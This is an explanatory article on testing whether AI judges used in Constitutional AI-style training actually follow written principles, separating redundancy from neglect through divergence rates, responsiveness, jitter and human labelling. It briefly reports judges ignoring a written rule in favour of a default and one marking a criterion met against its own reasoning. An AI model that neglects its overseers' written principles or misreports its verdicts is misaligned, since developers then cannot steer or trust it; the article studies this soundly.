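# When a written principle barely changes an AI judge's verdicts: telling a redundant principle from a neglected one

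## What a low-sensitivity result is and the two things it can mean

An AI judge is a language model that grades a response or picks the better of two. The responses usually come from another language model. Developers use AI judges to compare chatbots and produce training data, mostly because human graders are slower and more expensive. The judge usually also receives a written *principle*, an instruction such as "choose the less harmful response" that defines what counts as better. Some studies call it a rubric, a criterion or a policy.

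A language model can compare two responses even without a written principle, because its training has given it a tendency to favour some answers over others. The verdict it gives on a case without a principle is its *default*. Researchers often find that adding, removing or replacing a principle leaves most verdicts unchanged. This is a *low-sensitivity result*, and it has two possible explanations. The judge's default may already agree with the principle, or the judge may keep to its default even where the principle requires a different verdict.

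### From a principle to a training signal

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a format for the comparison. The prompt contains a conversation between a person and an assistant, then one principle, then two candidate responses labelled (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". The researchers then take the probability the judge gives each label and scale the two so that they add up to one. A result of 0.8 for (A) and 0.2 for (B) means the judge prefers (A), with some doubt.

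Constitutional AI, the training method that Bai and colleagues built on this format, uses such verdicts in place of human ones. The developer writes a short list of principles, called the constitution, and an assistant model produces two responses to each of many prompts. The judge compares each pair under a principle drawn at random from the list. A preference model learns to predict the judge's probabilities, so that it can score any response, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that score higher. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and generated 182,831 comparisons from them; human labels covered only helpfulness. They wanted, among other things, to avoid collecting new human labels each time the objective changed. A developer could rewrite a principle instead, but this works only if the new wording changes the judge's labels.

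The practice has changed since 2022, but it still uses AI verdicts made under written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company where Bai and colleagues worked, reported that its Claude models use the current constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. The developer doesn't always write the principles. For Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them, and the company turned the results into 75 principles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the judge in this arrangement as extending the judgment of the public body that chose the principles. If the judge keeps to its default instead, the public's choice has no effect on the trained model.

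### Two example principles

Two invented principles show how differently a judge's defaults can relate to a principle. F is "choose the response with fewer factual errors". N is "choose the response that gives the facts and leaves the decision to the user". Both closely resemble principles in the public constitution, which includes one about being grounded in facts, one about balanced information that reflects all sides, and one about respect for human autonomy.

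| Principle | The user's question | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | When did the Berlin Wall fall, and when did Germany reunify? | "The Wall fell on 9 November 1989. Germany reunified on 3 October 1990." | "The Wall fell on 9 November 1987. Germany reunified a year later." |
| N | Should I pay off my 6% student loan early or invest the money? | "Paying it off saves you 6% a year for certain. Shares have often returned more over long periods, but they can lose a third of their value in a bad year. It depends on how much risk you can live with." | "Pay off the loan. A certain 6% beats a return you can only hope for, and you will sleep better without the debt." |

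F requires response A, and almost any competent judge would pick A without F. N also requires response A, but it is harder to guess what a judge would pick without N. Only response B answers the user's direct question, so a judge whose training rewarded direct help may well choose B. Another judge might treat B as overconfident and choose A, in which case N would add nothing on this pair. Running the judge without N would show which response it picks by default.

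### How researchers usually test sensitivity

The usual test needs a fixed set of cases and two runs. The researcher runs the judge with the principle, runs it again without the principle or with a different one, and counts the cases on which the verdict changed. The share of changed verdicts is the *flip rate*. (Some of those changes may be noise, since a judge can contradict itself on an identical prompt.)

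Such results are still common with recent models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank eight anonymous answers to each of a set of doctors' questions. In the main condition the judges first scored the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. For a random 100 questions the same judges also ranked the answers on overall quality alone, with no criteria in the prompt. The two conditions agreed on 91.5% of pairs. But the main prompt also told the judges that their ranking need not follow the scores, so a judge that ranked on general impression was doing what it had permission to do. The five criteria are also close to what most people mean by a good medical answer. (Similar results exist for other kinds of change, as where Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues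 (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a small judge model kept most verdicts after a reversal of the criterion.)

Swapping principles can also make little difference further down the training pipeline. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained one preference model on principles against particular traits, such as a stated desire for power, and another on principles concerned only with what is best for humanity. The general version discouraged the traits nearly as well. The study compared trained preference models rather than counting changed verdicts. The researchers also cautioned that a very short constitution leaves important questions of value to an opaque AI model. The judge's defaults then fill in whatever the principle leaves out.

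A small flip rate also does not guarantee a small effect on the trained model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of training on AI labels, compares two summarisation models that differed only in the prompt used to produce their labels. The labels agreed with human preferences 76.1% and 78.0% of the time, yet human evaluators preferred the second model's summaries in 59% of comparisons. The second prompt was more detailed and also elicited step-by-step reasoning, so the gain cannot be attributed to the written instructions alone.

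### A study of judges under increasingly detailed instructions

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) shows the problem of interpretation most clearly. It examines how much an AI judge gains from being told more about what to look for. The paper was published in April 2025, but the preprint dates from August 2024, so the judges are older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.

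The researchers took eight public datasets in which people had scored texts on 34 criteria in all, from the fluency of news summaries to the logical correctness of worked solutions. They then scored the same texts with language models in four settings:

1. No instructions. The score is the model's perplexity on the text, a measure of how unexpected the wording is to the model. Text with low perplexity is text that the model could easily have produced itself.
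2. A generic prompt, which asks for a quality score from 1 to 5 and names no criterion.
3. A prompt that names the criterion, for example "Logicality", without defining it.
4. A full rubric, with a definition of the criterion and a description of what earns each score.

For every setting they computed the Pearson correlation between the model's scores and the human scores. It equals 1 when the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Murugadoss and colleagues report these averages for the judges that they ran in all three prompted settings:

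| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70b | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8b | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped most judges a little. Spelling it out then added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo and made Phi-3 Medium worse. The two smallest Llama and Mistral models gained about 0.05. The researchers concluded that AI judges benefit only a little from highly detailed instructions.

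One reading is that the judges ignore the instructions. Murugadoss and colleagues raise the worry that agreement with human scores might come from a preference for text that resembles the model's own training data, and their perplexity results are consistent with this. On criteria about how well a text presents its content, perplexity, which involves no instructions, correlated with human scores at 0.51, against 0.44 for a prompted judge. The judges' correlations were also all below 0.5, which left plenty of room for the full rubric to move their scores towards the human ones, but their scores mostly didn't change.

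The other reading is that the judges already score as the instructions describe. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest correlation under every prompt, including the generic one, and the researchers take this to mean that its prior knowledge already largely agrees with the human judgments. A model that already applies the usual meaning of "coherence" gains little from a definition of it. There may also be less room for improvement than there appears to be, because noise in the human scores keeps any judge's correlation below 1. The results by dataset also fit this reading. Averaged across judges, giving the full rubric instead of only the criterion's name raised the correlation most on two collections of short stories, from 0.262 to 0.318 on one and from 0.273 to 0.340 on the other. People had scored those stories on less conventional qualities such as surprise. On news summaries, which were scored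 on familiar criteria like fluency, the gain was 0.007.

This evidence doesn't settle which reading is right, because a correlation over a whole dataset doesn't show how the scores of individual texts changed. If the full rubric had led a judge to score every text one point lower, the correlation would be exactly the same. Two settings with equal correlations can also produce different scores for many texts, with the improvements and mistakes cancelling out. To decide between the readings, we would need each judge's score for each text with and without the rubric, and a set of texts on which the rubric clearly required a different score from the judge's default, but the researchers reported neither.

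### Redundancy and neglect

The texts missing from that study are *divergent cases*, where the principle requires one verdict and the judge's default is another. We can state both explanations of a low-sensitivity result in terms of these cases.

*Redundancy* means that divergent cases are rare, so the principle mostly requires what the judge would have done anyway. It depends on both the judge and the set of cases, and can disappear when either changes. F is probably redundant on pairs like the one about the Berlin Wall, but it may not be on a set where the response with more errors is also longer and more polished.

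*Neglect* means that the judge keeps its default verdict in most of the cases where the principle and that default disagree. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an example. A rubric required the user-visible output to be in Chinese. The output was in English, but the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, marked the requirement as met because English matched the language of the user's prompt. The judge had applied a general norm of matching the user's language instead of the written rule.

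A single error of this kind is no evidence of how common neglect is, and judges can be highly responsive to a written policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested judges that label content safe or unsafe. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and nearly all the changes went from unsafe to safe. Determining whether a judge neglects a principle requires evidence about that judge and that principle.

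A principle can be both redundant and neglected. Suppose a judge's default agrees with F on all but a handful of pairs, and in each of those the less accurate response is the more confident one. If the judge still chooses the confident response after F is added to the prompt, then F is redundant on this set and the judge also neglects it. Evidence that a principle is redundant is therefore not evidence that the judge would follow it over a conflicting default.

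The distinction matters most when someone later edits the principle. Editing a neglected principle will do little, because the judge was not using the old text and has no evident reason to use the new one. Editing a redundant principle may work well. The old text had no effect because the judge's default verdicts already agreed with it, and the judge may follow the new text as soon as it requires a verdict that differs from the default.

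## Why the same flip rate fits both explanations

A developer who plans to edit a principle needs to know whether the judge failed to apply the old text or already gave verdicts consistent with it. The flip rate can't show which, because it is the product of two separate quantities and is small whenever either of them is small.

### The formula

Suppose a researcher runs a judge on 1,000 pairs of responses, once without a principle and once with it, and the principle requires a definite choice on every pair. The *divergence rate*, δ (delta), is the share of pairs that are divergent cases. The judge's *responsiveness*, r, is the share of divergent cases in which adding the principle moves the verdict to the required side.

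The formula needs three assumptions. There are only two possible verdicts, so a verdict that changes can only become the other one. The judge has no *jitter*, which means that it never contradicts itself on an identical prompt. And adding the principle never moves a verdict away from the required side. Under these assumptions a verdict can change only on a divergent case, and it changes on a share r of them:

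flip rate = δ × r

The judge's *agreement* with the principle is the share of pairs on which its final verdict is the required one. The judge already agreed on the pairs that are not divergent, and it gains the pairs that moved:

agreement = (1 − δ) + δ × r

Redundancy is a low δ and neglect is a low r.

Economists use the same arithmetic to study persuasion. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the persuasion rate as the share of people who take an action after seeing a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. Its example is voting Republican after watching Fox News. Viewers who would have voted Republican anyway don't count, since the channel was "preaching to the converted". If the message pushes no one the other way, the persuasion rate equals the average effect divided by the share of people not already persuaded. For a judge, that gives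 r = flip rate ÷ δ.

Economists have the same problem of interpretation. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, discuss a Chinese school curriculum meant to change political attitudes. A small average effect could mean that few students were open to persuasion, or that the curriculum persuaded few of those who were. Better targeting might help in the first case, but in the second the curriculum needs rewriting.

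### Three judges

The table shows three invented judges, each tested on 1,000 pairs.

| Judge | δ | r | Divergent cases | Changed verdicts | Flip rate | Agreement with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 4% | 99% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 400 | 40 | 4% | 64% |
| C | 5% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 0% | 95% |

A and B have the same flip rate for opposite reasons. A's default verdict already matches the principle on 950 pairs, and A follows the principle on most of the others. B's default conflicts with the principle on 400 pairs, and B keeps its default on 360 of them. C's principle is redundant on these pairs, but C would neglect it on pairs where it conflicted with C's default.

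Suppose the developer rewrites the principle so that half of the pairs are divergent. If r stays the same, A changes 40% of its verdicts and ends with 90% agreement. B changes 5% and ends with 55%, and C changes none and ends with 50%. The real numbers would differ somewhat, because r depends on how strong the judge's default is on the particular cases.

### What the flip rate and agreement leave open

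A flip rate of 4% fits every pair of values whose product is 0.04, from δ = 4% with r = 100% to δ = 100% with r = 4%. Neither δ nor r can be smaller than the flip rate, so a flip rate of 70% would rule out both redundancy and neglect, but a flip rate of 4% leaves both explanations possible.

High agreement is no better as evidence that the judge follows the principle. C agrees with its principle on 95% of pairs and would do so without the principle in its prompt. For *C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and testing constitutions, researchers wrote 50 examples for ten principles, each with one response that fits the principle and one that doesn't, and showed them to Llama-3-8B in both orders. The model chose the fitting response 90.0% of the time with the matching principle in the prompt, and still chose it 77.1% of the time with a principle written for other questions.

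If the judge's agreement without any principle were 77.1%, δ would be 22.9% and r would be 12.9 ÷ 22.9, or about 56%. But the researchers attribute that figure mostly to principles that also applied to questions written for other principles, so agreement without any principle may have been lower. If it was 50%, r would be 80% for the same final agreement of 90.0%. Running the judge without a principle would show which estimate is closer.

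Agreement, like accuracy, also depends on the mix of cases. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested a generated checklist for grading security reports. The judge using it passed only 5.6% of the correct reports and failed 98.6% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy was 89% on a set in which nine reports in ten were flawed, and 52% on a balanced set. The researchers therefore report the two rates separately. A test of a principle likewise needs one rate for the divergent cases and another for the rest.

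More cases of the same kind don't help the researcher tell A from B either. They only make the estimate of the product δ × r more precise. At a flip rate of 4%, the margin of error falls from about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 pairs to about 0.12 points with 100,000.

Measuring δ and r separately distinguishes the two explanations. Measuring δ requires the judge's default verdict and the required verdict on each case. Measuring r requires enough divergent cases, which a natural test set may not contain. The required verdicts take the most work to obtain. Once the researcher has them, the flip rate and agreement are enough under the three assumptions, because δ = 1 − agreement + flip rate. For B, this gives 1 − 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.40.

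A list of several principles may not require a single verdict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge that read whole lists of principles agreed with a simple majority vote of the same principles on only 73.4% of pairs. On the remaining pairs, whether a case is divergent depends on how the researcher resolves conflicts between principles, so testing one principle at a time is simpler.

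### Jitter adds flips

Real AI judges contradict themselves even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's word choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% on repeated trials at temperature 1. At temperature 0 they were still 2.8% and 7.9%, probably because of small variations in how the provider's servers run the models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at temperature 0 on the same 50 comparisons and found an average flip rate of 6.4%.

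Let j be the rate at which two runs on an identical prompt disagree. Jitter creates a flip on some cases where the principle had no effect, and hides a flip on some cases where it worked. If j is the same for every case, the formula becomes:

flip rate = δ × r × (1 − j) + (1 − δ × r) × j

With j = 6.4%, A's flip rate rises from 4% to 9.9% and C's from 0% to 6.4%, although C still ignores the principle. A researcher who saw only C's 6.4% might conclude that the principle had some effect.

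The remedy is to run one of the prompts twice and measure j. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, which tests whether judges depend on the direction of a scoring scale. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, converted the new scores back and counted how many matched the old ones. On a set of news summaries, 80.8% of Gemma-4-31B's scores matched, as did 81.9% of GPT-5.4's. When the scale stayed the same, Gemma reproduced 97.7% of its own scores and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by 16.9 points for Gemma and only 4.2 for GPT-5.4, even though their match rates after the reversal were similar.

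For a judge with two verdicts, the correction is δ × r = (flip rate − j) ÷ (1 − 2j). It is approximate because jitter varies from case to case. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the 50 comparisons, but its average flip rate on the other ten was 32.2%.

Close calls like these can also distort r. Suppose the judge is nearly indifferent between two responses and happens to pick the wrong one in its single run without the principle. The researcher then counts the pair as divergent. If the judge happens to pick the right one in the run with the principle, the researcher credits the principle for the change. On pairs as unstable as those ten, a judge that ignored the principle could seem to follow it about a third of the time. Recording the default from several runs prevents most of this distortion.

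### Some flips move away from the principle

A principle can also make a verdict worse by its own standard. F, the principle about factual errors, might lead a judge to penalise a correct but surprising claim that it would otherwise have accepted. Let b be the share of non-divergent cases on which adding the principle moves the verdict away from the required side. Then:

flip rate = δ × r + (1 − δ) × b

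agreement = (1 − δ) × (1 − b) + δ × r

If a judge has 50 divergent cases in 1,000 and the principle moves 20 of them to the required side, r is 40%. If the principle also moves 20 of the other 950 to the wrong side, the flip rate is 4%, the same as for A and B. Agreement is then 95%, the same as without the principle.

Verdicts can often flip in the wrong direction. In one test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the rubric fixed and replaced a response that satisfied it with one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in the expected direction on 186 of 493 pairs and in the opposite direction on 88. Counting both gives a flip rate of 56%, which would make the judge look fairly sensitive. Some of the wrong-way flips were probably random variation, since the researchers ran the model at temperature 1, and they reported no repeated runs as a baseline.

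If some moves go the wrong way, dividing the gain in agreement by δ gives only a lower bound on r. In the example above, the bound is zero but r is 40%. Jun and Lee derive the same bound for persuasion, where some people may react against a message. Economists usually have to accept such a bound because they see each person either with the message or without it, but a researcher can run a judge on the same case with and without the principle and count the moves in each direction.

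*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) does something similar for judges that look for bias in a text. It compares each judge with its own decisions on clean text, and separately tests whether flips in two opposite directions are equally common. The formula also assumes two possible verdicts, but those judges can return three. With a third verdict, such as a tie, a judge can switch from its default without reaching the required verdict. That flip raises the flip rate but shouldn't count towards r.

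### Graded scores and verdict probabilities

Many judges give scores, which the researcher converts into verdicts with a pass mark or by comparing two responses. A principle can change the scores without changing any verdict. If a strict principle takes one point off every response, for example, their order stays the same, so comparing them gives the same verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses this distinction to determine what a developer has to do after replacing one judge with another. If every score has moved by the same amount, the developer can recalibrate the scores, but if the order of the responses has changed, they have to score everything again.

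When a pass mark turns scores into verdicts, the flip rate depends on where the mark is set. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 score security reports from 1 to 5. Among the reports that had missed a finding, 95.8% passed with a pass mark of 3, 58.3% with a mark of 4 and none with a mark of 5. Suppose a new principle lowered each of these scores by one point. The flip rate would be 37.5% with a pass mark of 3, 58.3% with a mark of 4 and 0% with a mark of 5, even though the principle changed the scores by the same amount each time.

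The formula still holds for the verdicts, but r is now only the share of divergent cases in which the principle shifts the score far enough to change the verdict. A low r can therefore mean that the scores didn't move, or that they moved too little.

A judge that picks (A) or (B) has a similar hidden score, the probability it gives each answer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls the printed verdict a "one-bit degradation" of this score.

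On the student loan question, one judge might give response B a probability of 0.95 without principle N and 0.60 with it, while another gives B 0.95 both times. Neither verdict changes, so both judges have r = 0 on this case, but only the first responded to the text. The probability can also move on a case that isn't divergent. A judge that already favours A might raise A's probability from 0.85 to 0.98 when the prompt includes N. These shifts matter in training because the preference model in Constitutional AI learns from the probabilities. They don't prove that the judge understood the principle, since irrelevant text can shift a probability too.

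Probabilities can add useful information to the scores a judge prints. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for combining the scores of AI judges, reached a mean rank correlation of 0.263 from the printed scores alone and 0.367 after adding scores computed from probabilities. But some judges give one verdict nearly all the probability, which leaves almost nothing to measure. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that Gemma typically gave the losing verdict a probability of about one in ten billion.

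When a judge reasons before it answers, the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the judge writes it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concludes that the probability of the verdict word then reveals nothing about how close the decision was. One alternative is to ask the judge to state a probability. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared both methods on 490 pairs and found that the stated probabilities missed the actual win rates by 0.12 on average, and the word probabilities by 0.27. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that a well-designed request for stated confidence now works better than word probabilities on GPT models, the only proprietary family where a fair comparison was still possible.

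Calibration matters less in a test of a principle than in these studies, because the researcher compares the judge with itself. If neither kind of probability is available, the researcher can run each prompt many times and use the share of runs with each verdict. A change from 19 runs in 20 for response B to 12 in 20 is the same kind of evidence as a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.60, though it takes 20 times as many runs.

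## Recording the judge's default and what the principle requires

δ depends on the judge's default and the required verdict on each pair. The judge supplies the first. People should supply the second, because a judge that neglects a principle is a poor source on what that principle requires.

### Choosing a baseline

A researcher can run the judge "without the principle" in several ways. If principle N asks for the response that gives the facts and leaves the decision to the user, the researcher can remove N, replace it with a generic instruction, or replace it with another principle of the same length that has nothing to do with the pair.

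| Baseline | What the prompt contains instead of N | What the comparison with N controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | Only the question, the two responses and a request for a letter | Nothing: any effect of the added text counts as an effect of N |
| Generic instruction | "Choose the better response." | The effect of asking the judge to choose on quality |
| Irrelevant principle | "Choose the response that uses British spelling and writes out every date in full." | The effect of adding any specific principle of that length |

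The empty prompt is closest to the definition of a default, but it doesn't tell the judge what to look for. The generic instruction does, and it usually gives the most useful record of the default. It is still a weak principle, and its wording can matter. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model, which scores responses, that had been trained to follow principles in its prompt. On pairs with a short correct response and a long, well-formatted wrong one, "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" could give worse results than the vaguer "Good responses are preferred".

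The irrelevant principle measures how many verdicts change just because the prompt contains another instruction. If N changes no more verdicts than that, the flips don't show that the judge responded to N's content. But it is hard to find an irrelevant principle. In *C3AI*, principles written for other questions often applied to the question at hand. Even a principle that looks irrelevant can affect the results. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model on reasoning problems where one response in each pair was correct. The model chose correctly 74.5% of the time under the principle "ethical compliance" and 69.4% under "accuracy of information". The gap may be noise, but it is a reason to try two or three irrelevant principles instead of one.

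The rest of the prompt, including its layout, should stay the same in every run. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split scoring rubrics into lists of separate points without otherwise changing them. Agreement among their five AI judges on news summaries fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

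### Position bias and jitter

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues measured it in the reward model that Yu and colleagues trained. The model was right on 77.1% of pairs when the correct response came first and on 65.1% when it came second, but right in both orders on only 62.6%. It therefore chose whichever response came first on 14.5% of pairs, and whichever came second on 2.5%. If a researcher had shown each pair in only one order, the recorded default on those 17% of pairs would have depended on the order alone.

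The researcher can control for order effects by running each pair in both orders and accepting a default only if the same response wins both times. This doesn't rule out random variation between runs, because a judge that chooses at random will still pick the same response in both orders half the time. Repeated runs make that much less likely. Suppose the researcher runs each pair ten times, five in each order, and accepts a default only if one response wins at least nine. A judge that chooses at random would meet this threshold on about 2% of pairs, and a judge that always chooses the first response would never meet it. A judge that prefers one response 90% of the time would meet it on about 74% of pairs.

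Han and Kim paid about $237 for 129,770 judge requests, so ten runs on each of 1,000 pairs would cost about $18 at the same average price. But at temperature 0, repeated runs can agree even on a close call, because the judge nearly always gives whichever verdict is slightly more probable. The researcher can detect these close calls by repeating the runs at a higher temperature.

Jitter varies a lot between judges. Han and Kim scored the same summaries three times on a scale from 1 to 5 and counted how often two runs gave different scores. The rate was 24.6% for GPT-6 Luna, 8.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which they ran at temperature 0. When they made the rubric's wording clearer, the rate rose to 11.3% for Opus 5.5 but fell from 10.2% to 5.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The researcher should therefore measure jitter separately for the prompt with the principle and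 the prompt without it.

A pair that fails the nine-out-of-ten check has no stable default, and the researcher should count such pairs separately.

### Rewriting responses to fit a principle

Marx (2025), in *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, rewrote responses to fit a principle and checked whether a reward model gave the new versions higher scores. The reward model was never shown the principle.

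He started with 200 responses marked as "rejected" in an Anthropic harmlessness dataset. The public input process behind Anthropic's public constitution had sorted its participants into two opinion groups, and he used the ten principles with the most agreement in each group. For each response and principle, GPT-4o-mini wrote a critique of how the response fell short of the principle, then revised the response. Two small reward models scored both versions. He took each reward model's average change in score as its sensitivity to that principle.

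Scores generally rose after the rewriting. Both reward models were most sensitive to "The AI should have good qualities" and "The AI should tell the truth". They also gave similar results for the other principles. Marx attributes this similarity to the models having the same developer and training data.

A rise in score suggests that the reward model already favours what the principle requires, so this method can give evidence that the principle is redundant. It can't detect neglect, because the reward model never receives the principle.

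The evidence of redundancy is also uncertain. Marx points out that reward models tend to score GPT-4o-mini's text highly anyway, partly because of features like good formatting. This may explain part of the result for "good qualities", a principle that invites general improvement. A useful control would be to have GPT-4o-mini improve each response without any principle and subtract the resulting rise in score. Marx also rescaled each model's sensitivities to add up to 1, so they show which principles raised its scores most but not how much the scores rose. An average can also rise while many individual scores fall, and δ depends on the individual cases.

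### Labelling what the principle requires

The people who label the pairs should see the principle, the question and the two responses, but not the judge's verdicts. Seeing the verdicts could bias their labels toward the judge's default. That would make δ too small, so a neglected principle would look redundant.

Each person gives one of four answers: response A, response B, "does not apply" or "unclear". "Does not apply" means the principle gives no reason to prefer either response. "Unclear" means the principle is relevant but reasonable readers could disagree about which response it favours.

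Many principles apply to few cases. Clifford and colleagues had language models write principles to explain human preferences, then apply each principle to each pair, with "not applicable" as an option. In one dataset of 520 pairs, the median principle applied to 0.4% of them, or about two pairs. Some were as narrow as a preference for more specific hashtags.

If the labellers can't say that a principle doesn't apply, the results can be badly wrong. Suppose N applies to 200 of 1,000 pairs and conflicts with the judge's default on 20 of them, so δ is 10% among the pairs where N applies. If the labellers have to choose a response on the other 800 pairs too, they will choose more or less at random, and about 400 of their choices will conflict with the default. δ will then seem to be 42%. Even if the judge followed N on all 20 pairs where N conflicts with its default, r would seem to be about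 5%, because the judge had no reason to change its verdict on the other 400. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the judge neglects N.

Having three people label each pair is reasonable. The researcher can accept a label when all three agree and treat the rest as unclear. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the difficult cases, so the results may not apply to them. The labels don't depend on the judge, so the researcher can reuse them for other judges, though each judge needs its own record of defaults.

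### Why another AI judge is a poor substitute

A stronger AI judge could label the pairs much more cheaply, but it may share the tested judge's defaults. Suppose both favour a direct recommendation even when their prompts contain N. The labelling judge will mark the direct recommendation as the response N requires, and the tested judge's default will match that label. The researcher will then conclude that N is redundant even though both judges are neglecting it.

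AI judges also disagree about what principles mean. Clifford and colleagues gave six models the same principles and the same pairs. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they agreed about which response it favoured in about 73% of cases, while a single model agreed with its own earlier answers in about 81%. Much of the disagreement between models therefore comes from each model's own inconsistency, but labels would still depend on the choice of model. Most of the six were small or are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current frontier models may agree more often.

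The choice of method also matters when a researcher wants one verdict from a whole list of principles. Clifford and colleagues compared an AI judge that reads the list with a majority vote over the individual principles. The judge matched human preferences on 64.5% of pairs and the vote on 60.7%, so neither was clearly right. With less ambiguous principles, agreement between the two methods rose from 73% to 78%, but more than a fifth of the verdicts still depended on the method.

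One possible solution is to use several AI judges and clarify the principle until they agree. Han and Kim tested this with five judges from three companies. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the judges had disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but agreement with human experts, measured as a rank correlation, did not detectably change (estimated difference −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria set in advance.

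Han and Kim suggest that the editor model could not know which reading of an ambiguous instruction the human experts had used. It could get the judges to agree on a reading, but that reading might differ from the experts'. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, which may have made agreement easier to reach. Rewriting an equal number of other parts of the rubrics barely changed agreement among the judges, so the gain in agreement came from rewriting the disputed parts.

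An AI judge can also record a verdict that contradicts its own reasoning. In a trial for the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed a criterion because it asked follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met. AI judges are still useful for finding ambiguous wording before labelling starts. If several disagree about a principle, the person who wrote it can decide what it should mean.

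### Calculating δ

The formula from the previous section assumes that the principle requires a definite verdict on every pair. The researcher therefore removes the pairs that people labelled "does not apply" or "unclear". Suppose a set has 400 pairs, and people give 90 of them the first label and 30 the second. That leaves 280 pairs:

| The judge's default | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The response N requires | 190 |
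| The other response | 56 |
| No stable default | 34 |

The divergence rate is 56 ÷ 280 = 20%. If the researcher also counted all 34 unstable pairs as divergent, it would be 90 ÷ 280 = 32%. Reporting both figures shows how much the estimate depends on the unstable pairs.

N is therefore not redundant on these cases. Suppose adding N changes only 2% of verdicts after correcting for jitter. Since r can't be larger than the flip rate divided by δ, r is at most about 10%, so the judge neglects N.

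### Two ready-made tests

PrincipleBench, from Wang and colleagues, and RABench, from Yu and colleagues, test whether judges and reward models follow written principles.

| | PrincipleBench | RABench |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Clarity of expression, accuracy of facts, alignment with the prompt, avoidance of repetition, language compliance, completeness of essential information, adherence to the prompt's requirements | 50 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, drawn from a pool of 200 |
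| Cases | 487 pairs | 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs |
| Source of the labels | Three people, who all had to agree | Four AI judges, with a check by two people |
| Result for the same judge without a principle | None | None, but there is a result for a version trained and run without principles |

PrincipleBench has suitable labels, and a judge that compares two responses gets credit only if it picks the right one in both orders. But its seven principles describe qualities that almost any judge already favours. Wang and colleagues tested three reward models that score a response without reading any principle, and these chose the required response in 87.5% to 89.7% of pairs. The best model that read the principles reached 91.6%. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model follows principles.

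One of the three models was trained on data similar to the best model's and scored 89.5%. If the best model also scored 89.5% without a principle, its δ would be 10.5%. The principles would then have raised its accuracy by 2.1 points, or about ten pairs, so we could conclude only that r is at least 20%. This is a rough illustration, because the two are different models.

RABench probably contains more divergent cases. Some of the principles in its pool are ordinary, such as "Good responses should demonstrate coherent thought processes", but others ask for a tone or style that a judge might not favour by default. The reward model that Yu and colleagues trained to follow principles was right on 81.9% of pairs. A version they trained and ran without principles was right on 67.4%. If the first model were also right on 67.4% of pairs without a principle, δ would be 32.6% and r at least 44%. On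 these assumptions, 81.9% on RABench is stronger evidence of following than 91.6% on PrincipleBench.

RABench's labels are less independent. Four AI judges produced them, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Yu and colleagues then tested those three models on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy, 82.5%, perhaps partly because it was being compared with its own earlier judgments. The two people who checked the labels decided whether the AI judges' ranking was valid, instead of ranking the responses themselves.

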